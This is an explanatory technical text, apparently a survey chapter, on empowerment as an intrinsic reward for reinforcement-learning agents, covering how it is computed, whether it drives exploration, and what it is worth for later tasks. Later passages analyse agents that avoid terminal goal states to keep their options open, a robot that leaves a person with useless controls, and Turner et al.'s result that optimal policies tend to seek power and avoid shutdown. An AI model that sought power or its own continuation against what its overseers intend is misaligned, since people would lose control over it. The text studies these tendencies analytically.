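In a noisy world, one sequence of actions can have several outcomes, and counting reachable states no longer gives the right value. Researchers then usually turn to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972 and which Tiomkin and colleagues adapted for process empowerment. Salge and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Give every action sequence $a$ the same probability $p_0(a)$. Other starting values also work if none is zero, because the algorithm can never bring back a sequence with zero probability.
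2. Measure how distinctive the outcomes of each sequence are, compared with the outcomes that the current mixture of sequences produces:

$$d_k(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \ln \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b p_k(b)\, p(s' \mid s, b)}.$$

3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $e^{d_k(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Estimate empowerment as the average of the $d$ values under the new probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

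In the top-left corner of the walled 5 by 5 grid, for example, "up", "left" and "stay" all leave the agent in place. If all five actions are equally likely, the agent stays put 60% of the time and moves right or down 20% of the time each. The value of $d$ is $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ for the three staying actions and $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ for the other two. Step 3 turns the probability of each staying action from 0.2 into 1/3, and that of "right" and "down" from 0.2 into 1. After rescaling, the staying actions have a probability of 1/9 each, and "right" and "down" have 1/3 each. All three outcomes are now equally likely, and the estimate is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, or 1.58 bits.

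In a deterministic world, a single update always gives the answer. Noise makes the outcomes of different sequences overlap, so the algorithm approaches the answer gradually. Jung and colleagues allowed up to 150 updates per state.

### How the number of sequences grows

The updates are simple, but the algorithm needs a list of every action sequence. With $N$ actions and a horizon of $n$ steps, there are $N^n$ sequences. Crafter has 17 actions, so a horizon of five steps gives $17^5 = 1{,}419{,}857$ sequences.

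The amount of computation can grow even faster in continuous worlds. Jung and colleagues simulated 200 outcomes for each sequence and calculated how likely every other sequence was to produce each outcome. The computation per update therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences. The table applies their method to two of their machines and, hypothetically, to Crafter.

| World | Actions | Steps | Sequences | Calculations per update |
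|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 3 | 125 | 3.1 million |
| Acrobot | 3 | 5 | 243 | 11.8 million |
| Crafter | 17 | 5 | 1,419,857 | 400 trillion |

At a billion calculations per second, one update for one state of Crafter would take more than four days, and a greedy agent has to score the state each of its 17 actions leads to. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment could not be computed in real time even for the pendulum, bicycle and acrobot, which rules the method out for most robots. Jung and colleagues had already reduced the computation for the bicycle and acrobot by holding each action for four simulation steps, so that five choices covered 20 steps of movement.

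In a deterministic world, a much better shortcut is to keep a list of the states reached so far and extend it one step at a time, instead of going through every action sequence. On an open grid, for example, the 3,125 five-step sequences end in only 61 different cells. The shortcut helps less when nearly every sequence leads to a different state, as in a world with many movable objects.

Another option is to discard most of the sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a method by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv called *impoverished empowerment*, in which the agent examines all sequences over a short horizon, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and then starts again from the states where those few end. Suppose an agent with five actions keeps ten of its 3,125 five-step sequences and extends each by another five steps. It examines 34,375 sequences in total, compared with 9.8 million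 for the full ten-step calculation. However, it may drop a sequence whose value would only have appeared later.

For machines with continuous controls, a program can approximate the dynamics near each state as linear with Gaussian noise. It can then use the formula for small actions from earlier sections instead of the whole list, and the main computation is one matrix calculation. But Salge and colleagues point out that this approximation smooths over sudden gains in control, such as when a box comes within reach, which empowerment is otherwise particularly good at detecting.

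### Estimating control with neural networks

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende avoid listing the sequences in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They use one neural network, the *source*, to propose a sequence of actions. The agent carries it out, and a second network, the *decoder*, tries to infer the sequence from the states where it began and ended. The method relies on the inequality

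$$I(A; S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(a \mid s, s')\right],$$

where $q$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence that the agent actually carried out. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, like the one for skills described earlier. Training improves the decoder's guesses, and it shifts the source towards sequences that the decoder can recognise while keeping the choice of sequences varied. Another output learns to predict the resulting score from the starting state. After training, one pass through that network gives an estimate of the state's empowerment.

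The decoder produces far fewer probabilities because it predicts one action at a time. For a five-step sequence with 17 possible actions at each step, it produces five sets of 17 probabilities, or 85 numbers instead of 1.4 million.

In return, the designer gets a lower bound instead of an exact value. In a state where four actions lead to four different outcomes and the source chooses each action equally often, the agent has 2 bits of control. If the decoder gives the right action a probability of 0.7 each time, the bound is $2 + \log_2 0.7 = 1.49$ bits. If the decoder has learned nothing and gives each action a probability of 0.25, the bound is zero. The agent's control is the same in both cases, so a low score may only mean that the decoder has had little training in that state.

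The method introduces error in two other ways. With continuous actions, the source could raise its score by spreading its actions over an ever wider range, so Mohamed and Rezende limit its entropy. This limit changes the relative weight of the two terms in the bound. The output that predicts the final score is also an approximation, and could be too high or too low.

These errors were modest in small grid worlds, where the exact values can be calculated. The true values ranged from about 1.5 to 3 nats. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1, lay 0.083 nats below the true values, and accounted for about 90% of the variation. Researchers can't make the same check in the large worlds the method is meant for, because they can't calculate the exact values there.

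The method also replaces some of the computation with experience. The networks learn from the results of the agent's actions, so the method needs no model of the transition probabilities, but the agent has to act a great many times. When researchers used a related bound to estimate empowerment from skills in Crafter, training took a billion steps.

### Options the agent has not found

An agent needs a lot of experience to estimate empowerment because a rare outcome can matter as much as a common one. Jung and colleagues consider a state with 101 actions, 100 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives a mutual information between action and outcome of only 0.055 nats, although the empowerment is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats.

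An inexperienced agent can still get this state wrong. The maximisation only finds the second outcome if the agent's model includes it, and an agent that tries actions at random has a 37% chance of missing the unusual action in 100 attempts. It needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Until it tries that action, its model predicts the same outcome for every action, so the agent scores the state at zero.

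The mistake can become permanent, because an agent that scores this state at zero will prefer almost any other state. It leaves and never makes the attempts that would correct the score. A curious agent would have a reason to stay until it had tried everything.

Long sequences make random trials even less informative. Jung and colleagues describe a state in which one action leaves the agent where it is and the other traps it permanently in a second state. Only one of the 32 possible five-step sequences avoids the trap, and only one of about a million 20-step sequences does. The empowerment of the starting state is $\ln 2$ at every horizon, because the agent can always choose to stay out of the trap or enter it. But an agent that tried random 20-step sequences would almost never learn that it can stay out.

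A model of single steps solves this problem, because the agent only has to see what each action does in each state to work out the result of any sequence. Jung and colleagues learned one-step models this way and chained their predictions together. The agent then needs less experience, but it still has to compute scores for a long list of sequences, and prediction errors can build up along each one.

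It also helps that empowerment is local. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent only needs to know the dynamics around its current state and along its path, so it may never have to explore most of the world. For the same reason, it may never find a better place outside the region it knows.

### Whether empowerment leads to exploration

To measure its control, an agent needs a model of what its actions do. In much of the early work the designer supplies an accurate model, but otherwise the agent has to explore to learn one. The definition of empowerment contains no reward for improving the model, so something other than empowerment may have to make the agent explore.

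In an early experiment that Salge and colleagues mention, an AIBO robot dog moved its head in a fixed, regular pattern, and the researchers used the camera images to work out how its actions affected what it saw. The robot needed no motivation to explore because the researchers had already decided which movements it would make.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed early models of artificial curiosity, raised the general objection in 2010. According to Massari and colleagues, he argued that earlier work on empowerment assumed an accurate model, and that maximising empowerment doesn't necessarily maximise *information gain*, the amount by which new observations improve the agent's model.

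Uncertainty can even lead the agent to avoid unfamiliar states, because uncertainty in its model enters the calculation as noise and lowers those states' estimated empowerment. An unfamiliar machine that would respond perfectly to its controls may then score as badly as one that responds at random. Salge and colleagues regard it as an open question how an agent should tell the two apart.

They reply that better knowledge also means better control. Suppose an agent finds a panel with two buttons and two lamps. It knows that each button lights a different lamp, but not which, and considers both wirings equally likely. Under its current model, each button lights either lamp half of the time, so the panel offers 0 bits of control. Pressing a button reveals the wiring and gives the agent 1 bit. An agent that only uses its current model has no reason to press a button, but one that can also predict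 how its model will change can predict that one press will raise its estimated empowerment from 0 to 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that maximising empowerment could lead to exploration if the agent's calculation included the effect of learning on its model. An inequality they take from Capdepuy's work supports this hypothesis. Averaged over the possible situations, an agent that knows which situation it is in has at least as much empowerment as one that doesn't. If the unknown wiring counts as part of the situation, learning about it can't lower the agent's empowerment on average and may raise it.

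The reply works for the panel because the agent already considers the right two possibilities. An agent certain that all 101 actions do the same thing expects to learn nothing from trying them. The agent also gains no empowerment from learning about things it can't affect, unless they change what its actions do. And the calculation becomes much larger, because the agent has to compute its empowerment under every model it might end up with.

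The effect can't occur with some estimators. Massari and colleagues point to one that assumes a fixed amount of noise between the agent's actions and its sensors. Learning can't reduce that noise, so they conclude that the estimator can't drive exploration.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example in which an agent's world includes an alarm and a display with a digit the agent can change. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit while the display is active, and zero when the display is off or during the alarm's turn. The agent is therefore rewarded for keeping the ability to change the digit, whether or not it learns anything new about its world.

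### A test in three grid worlds

Massari and colleagues tested the reply to Schmidhuber's objection. They compared three agents in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds where the agent sees only a seven-by-seven square of tiles, mostly in front of it. The baseline agent used a standard learning algorithm and received a reward only when it completed the task. The second was also rewarded for novelty. It trained a network to compress and reconstruct its view, and received a larger reward when the reconstruction was poor, as it tends to be for unfamiliar views. The third had the empowerment-inspired reward described earlier.

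In MultiRoom, the agent must walk through three small rooms separated by closed doors. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. In KeyCorridor, it must fetch a key from behind one door, unlock another and pick up a ball. The researchers trained each agent ten times on each task and recorded how many frames, or time steps, it needed before it succeeded consistently.

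| Task | Baseline | Novelty reward | Empowerment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The clearest result is for MultiRoom, where both intrinsic rewards helped a great deal. The empowerment agent learned about ten times as fast as the baseline, and the novelty agent about twice as fast again. All of these differences were highly significant, with p-values below 0.001. (The ratio to the baseline is only approximate, because the researchers entered 10 million frames for any run that never succeeded. The spread of the baseline's results suggests that most of its runs were at or near that limit.)

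In DoorKey, none of the differences was significant. The baseline and the empowerment agent each failed in one of their ten runs, which made both averages much higher. Without the failed runs, the baseline would average about 2.0 million frames and the empowerment agent about 1.9 million. That difference is still not significant, but the novelty agent is then significantly faster than both.

KeyCorridor is the only task where empowerment did best. The empowerment agent learned significantly faster than the novelty agent (p = 0.001) and the baseline (p = 0.041). The result against the baseline is weak because the researchers used one-sided tests and chose which direction to test after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would double the p-value to about 0.08, above their threshold of 0.05. The baseline also solved this task within 250,000 frames, so there was less need for extra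 exploration than in the other two tasks.

Massari and colleagues also adjusted the agents by hand for each task before the ten runs. They gave the empowerment reward a weight of 0.0001 in MultiRoom and DoorKey but an eighth of that in KeyCorridor, and changed the size of its networks. The novelty reward had a weight of 0.0002 in MultiRoom and 0.0001 elsewhere. The table doesn't include the frames used to find these settings. A designer who faced a new task would have to spend frames on the same kind of tuning, and would need the task's external reward to judge which setting worked best.

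The faster learning doesn't show that the agents explored to gain control, because the researchers didn't measure how much of the world the agents saw or how good their models became. The reward also depended on two networks that were still learning, so it may have partly reflected differences in how fast they learned. The researchers call the results preliminary, note that both intrinsic rewards rely on assumptions and approximations, and ask for more work on whether maximising empowerment consistently leads to exploration.

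### Adding a reward for uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to give unfamiliar states the benefit of the doubt. Jung and colleagues did this in an experiment where an agent had to learn the dynamics of a pendulum while trying to maximise its empowerment. The agent's model gave each prediction together with a measure of how uncertain it was. Rescaled to a number $u$ between 0 and 1, the uncertainty changed the score of a state from $\mathcal{E}$ to

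$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}} = \mathcal{E} + u\,(\ln N_{\text{seq}} - \mathcal{E}),$$

where $N_{\text{seq}}$ is the number of action sequences. A state that the agent could predict well kept its own score. A completely uncertain one received $\ln N_{\text{seq}}$, the highest empowerment that any state could have. With 125 sequences, that is 4.83 nats. The agent therefore tried actions with uncertain results first, and went back to seeking empowerment as its model improved.

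The empowerment agent learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it within three episodes of 500 steps. The researchers compared it with RMAX, an algorithm that also learns a model and treats unvisited states as attractive, but that aimed to minimise a penalty for being away from the upright position. RMAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states. Once trained, RMAX had a lower penalty, about 56 per episode against 78 for the empowerment agent.

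Much of the difference in speed probably comes from the models. The empowerment agent's model could generalise from a few observations to nearby states, while RMAX had to try every action in essentially every cell of its grid. The experiment also lacked a comparison agent with the same model and treatment of uncertainty but without empowerment. Still, it suggests that empowerment can usefully limit exploration driven by uncertainty, since the agent stopped exploring the rest of the state space once it could predict how to reach the top.

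### Novelty first, then control

Robots that handle objects face a harder version of the problem, because most random movements never touch the object. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, trained simulated robot arms to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere. The robot received external reward only when the object was above a certain height. They computed empowerment over the state of the object, so the robot got no reward for merely moving its arm.

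At the start of training, the arm moves at random through empty space, where its actions have no effect on the object. Nearly all the data come from states with zero empowerment, so the networks that estimate empowerment have almost nothing to learn from. Dai and colleagues solved this by adding a novelty reward for object movements that the robot could not yet predict. They gave this reward more weight early in training, which brought the robot into contact with the object, and gave empowerment more weight later.

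They also simplified empowerment by having the robot look only one step ahead. Its reward was the effective empowerment of its current policy, so there was no separate search for the best action distribution. They accept that this gives up the best long-term solution to make the calculation feasible for a robot with continuous movements.

Without an intrinsic reward, the simulated Fetch robot earned almost nothing in any of its three lifting tasks. With a combined reward for novelty and empowerment, it lifted the objects sooner than with novelty alone or with a reward for disagreement between several predictive models. A second robot, the PR2, gave a similar result with a box. For the Fetch robot, the combined reward helped most with the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away easily. The robot learned to pick up the cylinder directly from above only with the combined reward; with novelty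 alone, it knocked the cylinder over first. In the Fetch robot's box task, however, the disagreement reward did better after long training.

Since novelty alone was one of the comparisons, these results are good evidence that empowerment added something, but it needed considerable help. The main experiments did not test empowerment alone, and the researchers explain that estimating it accurately depends on enough early contact with the object. They also used a different estimation method for each of the two robots, choosing whichever performed best, and increased the external reward for the harder tasks.

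Reusing old experience could further reduce the amount of new experience an agent needs. But the networks that calculate the intrinsic reward change during training, so stored rewards soon go out of date. In the sphere task, Dai and colleagues recalculated the reward each time they reused a stored experience, and the robot needed much less new experience to learn.

### Which kind of curiosity to add

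Novelty differs from information gain because a view can be new without teaching the agent anything about its actions. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares novelty, information gain and empowerment in two types of agent, one that keeps a table of what it has observed and another, Dreamer, that learns a neural network model of its world. Information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty in both. The study therefore pairs empowerment with information gain, which improves the model that an agent needs to compute its empowerment.

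It combines the two rewards both by adding them and by multiplying them, and the choice affects several of the problems described so far. In the example of the panel with two buttons, the agent could gain 1 bit of information from the first press, but before that press its model gives the panel 0 bits of empowerment. Adding the rewards gives 1 bit, so the agent has a reason to press, but multiplying them gives zero and leaves it without one.

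The product works better for the 64-position switch from the previous section because it falls to zero once the agent knows every setting, leaving the agent free to go elsewhere. With the sum, the agent would keep earning 6 bits per step. A designer might do best to start with the sum and change to the product later, but that adds another parameter to tune.

Simpler novelty rewards can also fail to produce useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* examines a bonus equal to one over the square root of a count, so rarer observations receive a larger bonus. In its alarm example, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection once the horizon reaches 64 steps, because the agent can collect enough reward from variety alone.

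## When high empowerment helps with a later task and when it does not

The argument that empowerment prepares an agent for a task it doesn't know yet has three premises:

1. In a highly empowered state, the agent can reach many different futures.
2. A task that arrives later will reward some futures more than others.
3. The more futures the agent can choose from, the better the best of them is likely to be.

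An agent without a task should therefore wait in a highly empowered state. The weak point in this argument is the inference that having more possible futures makes the best one better. This depends on the unstated assumption that rewards are spread evenly across the futures the agent can control.

For example, suppose an agent in the walled 5 by 5 grid must reach one particular cell for a reward of 1, but learns which cell only after choosing where to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward $k$ steps away is worth $0.9^k$. The table gives the average value of the task from the centre and from a corner.

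| Where the reward may be | Agent waits at the centre | Agent waits in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 25 cells, with equal probability | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Any of the four corners, with equal probability | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Always the corner where the agent could wait | 0.66 | 1 |

The centre is the better place only when every cell is equally likely to hold the reward. The agent also has to learn its task while it still has its options, and then give up its position to pursue the task.

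*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) gives a geometric version of the argument. Each policy produces a probability distribution over later states. The distance between two distributions is their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes of one with a code designed for the other. For example, the agent can step from an interior cell of the grid to any of five cells. The mixture that gives each cell a probability of one fifth is 2.32 bits away from each of the five certain outcomes, and any other mixture is further from at least one of them. An agent that maximises mutual information ends up with this central mixture, so according to the paper it should adapt faster, on average, to whatever task follows.

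The geometry alone does not justify that expectation. The central mixture minimises the largest distance to any reachable distribution, not the average distance, and a distance in bits does not measure how long learning takes. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved that, for skills, the potential empowerment of a state equals this minimised largest distance. They asked separately whether potential empowerment helps with rewards.

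### A guarantee for discrete worlds

In their theorem, an agent in state $s$ has a set of skills. Someone draws a random reward for every state and shows the agent all of them, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its average result over many such draws is

$$J(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_z\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(S_+) \mid s, z\right]\right],$$

where $S_+$ is, as before, the state the agent is in at a random later time. Ji and colleagues prove that

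$$J(s) \ge \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s)}{2.02},$$

with the mutual information in nats. The constant $c \approx 0.80$ is the largest value that $\ln(1+x)/\sqrt{x}$ can take. If the skills carry 3 nats of information, which is equivalent to a reliable choice among 20 outcomes, the agent gets at least 1.49 on average. An agent that picked a skill without looking at the rewards would get zero on average, because the rewards are negative as often as positive.

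The proof starts from the fact that the best skill is at least as good as the better of one particular skill and a skill picked at random. If rewards are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a choice between these two is worth the standard deviation of the difference in their rewards divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The gain is therefore large if the skills lead to very different distributions over states. The proof then shows that the mutual information can't exceed $c$ times a measure of how different these distributions are.

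The theorem's most important assumption is that each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In the simplest version, all states have the same reward variance, so no state is more likely than another to matter. Because the draws are independent, a good reward in one state gives no information about the reward in the state next to it.

The variance of each reward equals the number of states. Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that the result doesn't depend on how finely the designer divides the world into states. If the designer splits every state into two halves with separate rewards, an agent that divides its time between the halves averages two draws, which halves the variance of what it gets. The scaling cancels this effect because doubling the number of states also doubles the variance of each reward.

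The theorem also assumes that the agent sees every reward and knows where each skill leads, so the agent does not need to explore or learn. It can only choose among the skills it already has. The theorem starts from state $s$, so it leaves out whatever the agent gave up to reach $s$.

Under these assumptions, the result justifies seeking empowerment, because a more empowered state has a higher guaranteed minimum. But the minimum can be far below the actual value. If 20 skills each lead reliably to a different one of 20 states, and we ignore the time the agent spends in its starting state, the average reward of the best skill is 8.4, while the guaranteed minimum is 1.49. With two skills and two states, the average is 0.80 and the minimum is 0.34. In their own small examples, Ji and colleagues found that the gap between the minimum and the actual value shrank as actions became more reliable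 and widened as the number of outcomes grew.

### Two clean outcomes against three blurred ones

A state with a higher guaranteed minimum value doesn't necessarily have a higher actual value, so the more empowered of two states can still be the worse place to wait for a later task. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, the agent has two skills, each of which always reaches its own target. From the second, it has three skills, each of which reaches its own target 77% of the time and each of the other two targets about 12% of the time.

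The table gives the empowerment of both states, ignoring time spent at the start, and the average reward of the best skill. The last row shows a variant with slightly less blur.

| Starting state | Empowerment | Average reward, variance equal to the number of targets | Average reward, variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, always reached | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
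| Three targets, 80% reliable | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With the scaling that Ji and colleagues use, the three blurred outcomes are better for adaptation than the two clean ones, although they provide little more than half as much empowerment. However, this scaling gives rewards a variance of 2 in one case and 3 in the other. If both starting states belonged to the same world, all the rewards would have the same variance, and the two clean outcomes would be slightly better. The 80% variant avoids this problem because it is better for adaptation than the clean pair under either scaling, and it still has less empowerment.

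The two measures disagree because errors reduce them by different amounts. In the 80% variant, blur removes 58% of the information that three perfectly reliable skills would carry, but only 30% of the reward that the agent could gain by choosing among them. Expected reward is proportional to probability, so a skill that goes wrong one time in five still delivers most of its value. Mutual information falls much faster because even occasional errors leave an observer much less sure which skill the agent was following.

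The differences in this example are small, and a designer might accept an occasional wrong ranking like this. In the other two counterexamples, the differences are not limited to small ones.

### Small differences in continuous worlds

In a continuous world, an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills that all end in almost the same place. Ji and colleagues construct a world with $K$ skills, each of which jumps to its own target and stays there. All the targets lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one point. The skills carry

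$$I(Z; S_+ \mid s) = \gamma \ln K$$

nats of information. The factor $\gamma$ appears because the random later time is the starting moment itself with probability $1-\gamma$, and the agent's position then reveals nothing about the skill.

Suppose the reward is *smooth*, meaning that it changes by at most 1 for every metre the agent moves. The expected rewards of any two skills then differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With 1,024 skills, a radius of 1 centimetre and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment, but the expected rewards of its best and worst skills differ by at most 0.018. With about a million skills it has 18 bits, and with a continuous range of skills its empowerment can be infinite, but the limit is still 0.018.

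This doesn't contradict the theorem for discrete worlds, which assumes that neighbouring states have independent rewards, so being able to choose between them always helps. Smooth rewards break that assumption because two points a millimetre apart must have nearly the same reward. The small dial described earlier has the same problem.

How serious this is depends on the task. A millimetre doesn't matter when a robot has to cross a room, and skill-learning methods that take distance into account should work better there. But if the robot has to enter the combination of a safe, a tiny turn of the dial can determine whether it succeeds. The reward for that task is not smooth, so the counterexample doesn't apply.

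### Rewards in the wrong places

Empowerment can also be useless in a discrete world if the rewards vary in ways that the agent's skills don't affect. Suppose an agent can move to any of $K$ rooms, and the reward depends on the weather but is the same in every room. The agent's empowerment grows with the number of rooms, but choosing a room doesn't increase its reward. Ji and colleagues prove the general case by constructing, for any number of skills, random rewards with a fixed total variance that give every skill the same expected reward.

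They also show how much of the guarantee remains in less extreme cases. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the scaled rewards have in any direction, compared with 1 in the original theorem, the guaranteed minimum shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, an agent with 3 nats is guaranteed 0.15 instead of 1.49. The agent does better than this minimum if its skills happen to control the parts of the world where rewards vary most.

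People usually want only a few particular things out of the many they could control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which a robot decides which controls a person can use for three steps. One set consists of seven on–off switches, none of which affects any of the person's four possible goals. The person can flip at most one switch per step, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible courses of events and 9 bits of empowerment. The other set lets the person bring about any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the switches, which makes every goal unreachable.

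A longer horizon makes this choice worse. With ten steps, the switches provide 30 bits and the useful controls 5.36 bits, because the person can flip switches repeatedly but needs to reach a goal only once.

The same paper tests 1,000 random worlds where neither problem can arise, because each world lasts only one step and contains nothing irrelevant to control. Each world had 50 states, with eight actions and five possible outcomes per state, and every outcome was treated as a possible goal. The paper ranked the states in each world twice, by empowerment and by how likely the agent was to reach a goal if it tried. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.58, so the rankings agreed on roughly four pairs of states out of five. Empowerment was therefore a fair guide to usefulness in these worlds.

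### A goal that ends the episode

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds, for example when it reaches the exit of a maze. The agent can do nothing once the simulated episode ends, so the goal state has zero empowerment. An agent that is also rewarded for empowerment may therefore prefer to stay out of the goal state.

Take an agent in an interior cell of the 5 by 5 grid, next to a goal with a reward of 1. The designer adds empowerment with a weight $\beta$, so that each step pays

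$$r_t + \beta\, \mathcal{E}(s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state the step leads to. If the agent enters the goal, it receives 1 and nothing more. If it stays in its cell, which has 2.32 bits of empowerment, it receives $2.32\beta$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to $23.2\beta$. The agent therefore refuses to enter when

$$23.2\,\beta > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta > 0.043.$$

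It won't enter later either, because it faces the same choice at every step. More training wouldn't change this, since staying outside is the best policy for the combined reward.

The acceptable weight depends on details that have little to do with the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying outside the goal is worth ten times as much, and the limit drops to 0.0043. If the discount factor is unchanged but every step outside the goal carries a penalty of 0.1, the discounted penalty for waiting forever is 1, and the limit doubles to 0.086. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon gives larger values, so the weight must be smaller.

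Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, combine external reward, weighted by $\alpha$, and empowerment, weighted by $\beta$, in one objective. In one version, the agent's reward includes the effective empowerment of its own policy. In the other, the agent first learns a policy for empowerment alone, then receives a fixed bonus in each state equal to the control that policy exerts there. For the first version, they prove that each state has a unique optimal value and that their method of computing it converges. But a policy that is optimal for the combined objective may not be good for the task, as the example of the agent next to the exit shows.

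The designer can avoid the refusal by reducing $\beta$ to zero during training, so that empowerment influences how the agent learns but not its final behaviour. Another option is *potential-based reward shaping*, which rewards the agent for changes in empowerment. If the bonus for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\beta(\gamma\mathcal{E}(s') - \mathcal{E}(s))$, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\beta\mathcal{E}(s_0)$ whatever the agent does from its starting state $s_0$, so the best policy for the task is still the best policy overall. The bonus may help the agent find that policy sooner, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to keep its options open.

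### Goal-directed empowerment

A designer may want such a reason if the task could change. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, propose to count only the options that are compatible with doing well at the current task. Let $Q(s, a^h)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the sequence of $h$ actions $a^h$ and acts optimally for the task from then on. They define the goal-directed empowerment of a state as

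$$\max_{p(a^h)} I(A^h; S_{t+h} \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A^h)\right] \ge \bar{Q}_s,$$

where $\bar{Q}_s$ is the lowest average performance the designer will accept in state $s$.

To compute it, they modify the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm so that each update multiplies the probability of a sequence by $e^{d(a) + \mu Q(s,a)}$ instead of $e^{d(a)}$. This favours sequences that are good for the task as well as those with distinctive outcomes, with $\mu$ setting the balance. At $\mu = 0$ the result is ordinary empowerment, and when $\mu$ is very large only sequences that are optimal for the task remain.

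An agent that moved towards states with more goal-directed empowerment might never reach the goal, because the measure counts good options but gives no extra weight to the best ones. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore use a separate rule for choosing actions. The agent scores each action by adding its immediate reward to a value for the next state, which combines empowerment with expected task reward weighted by $\mu$.

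They tested the method in grid worlds where each step carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached the goal, and where a move usually had a 20% chance of going sideways. On a 9 by 9 grid with $\mu = 0$, the agent had an average of 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment. With $\mu = 128$, it followed the optimal route, and most states had almost no empowerment. With $\mu = 0.25$, it always reached the goal but passed through states with higher empowerment where it could. By varying $\mu$ between the extremes, the designer can see how much empowerment the agent gives up for a given level of performance.

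When $\mu$ is small, the agent again stops short of the goal. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With $\mu = 0.03$ the agent stopped at the entrance, with $\mu = 0.04$ it stopped one cell in, and with $\mu = 0.17$ it went through. Standing still forever incurs an unlimited penalty in this task, but the score doesn't reflect that, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will behave optimally after the next few steps. At every step, the agent can therefore put off going through the tunnel as if it will do so later.

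Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the pause as a precaution against a change of goal, and they tested whether such caution helps. On an 18 by 18 grid, the optimal agent took the tunnel while the empowered agent took a longer way round. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell, and both agents headed for the new goal. Over 10,000 runs, the empowered agent did no worse than the optimal agent after the move, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open. The researchers counted rewards only after the goal moved, so the result doesn't show how much the empowered agent loses by taking the longer route when the goal stays put.

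The method was more clearly useful when the agent had two possible goals. In one grid, the path to the first goal crossed a cell with an extra penalty, and the path to the second crossed cells where moves often went wrong. With $\mu = 10.2$ the agent took the path through the unreliable cells, and with $\mu = 6.7$ it took the penalty to keep control. In both cases it first moved along the middle of the grid, where it could still reach either goal, and chose between them only when it had to.

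In all these experiments, the agents had a complete model of a small world. Computing goal-directed empowerment also required the optimal values $Q$, so someone had to specify the task and solve it first. The method can make an agent more flexible while it pursues a known goal, but it can't replace the goal.

### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. These symmetries exist in many worlds where something can shut down or destroy the agent. This result may seem to support empowerment more strongly.

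They define the *power* of a state as the average reward an agent can obtain from it, over a distribution of possible reward functions, if it acts optimally for each one:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front turns the sum into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

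This is close to $J$ in the theorem of Ji and colleagues, except that the agent can use any policy, not just its learned skills. Unlike empowerment, power depends directly on which rewards are likely. If all the reward is in a state the agent cannot leave, that state has the highest power.

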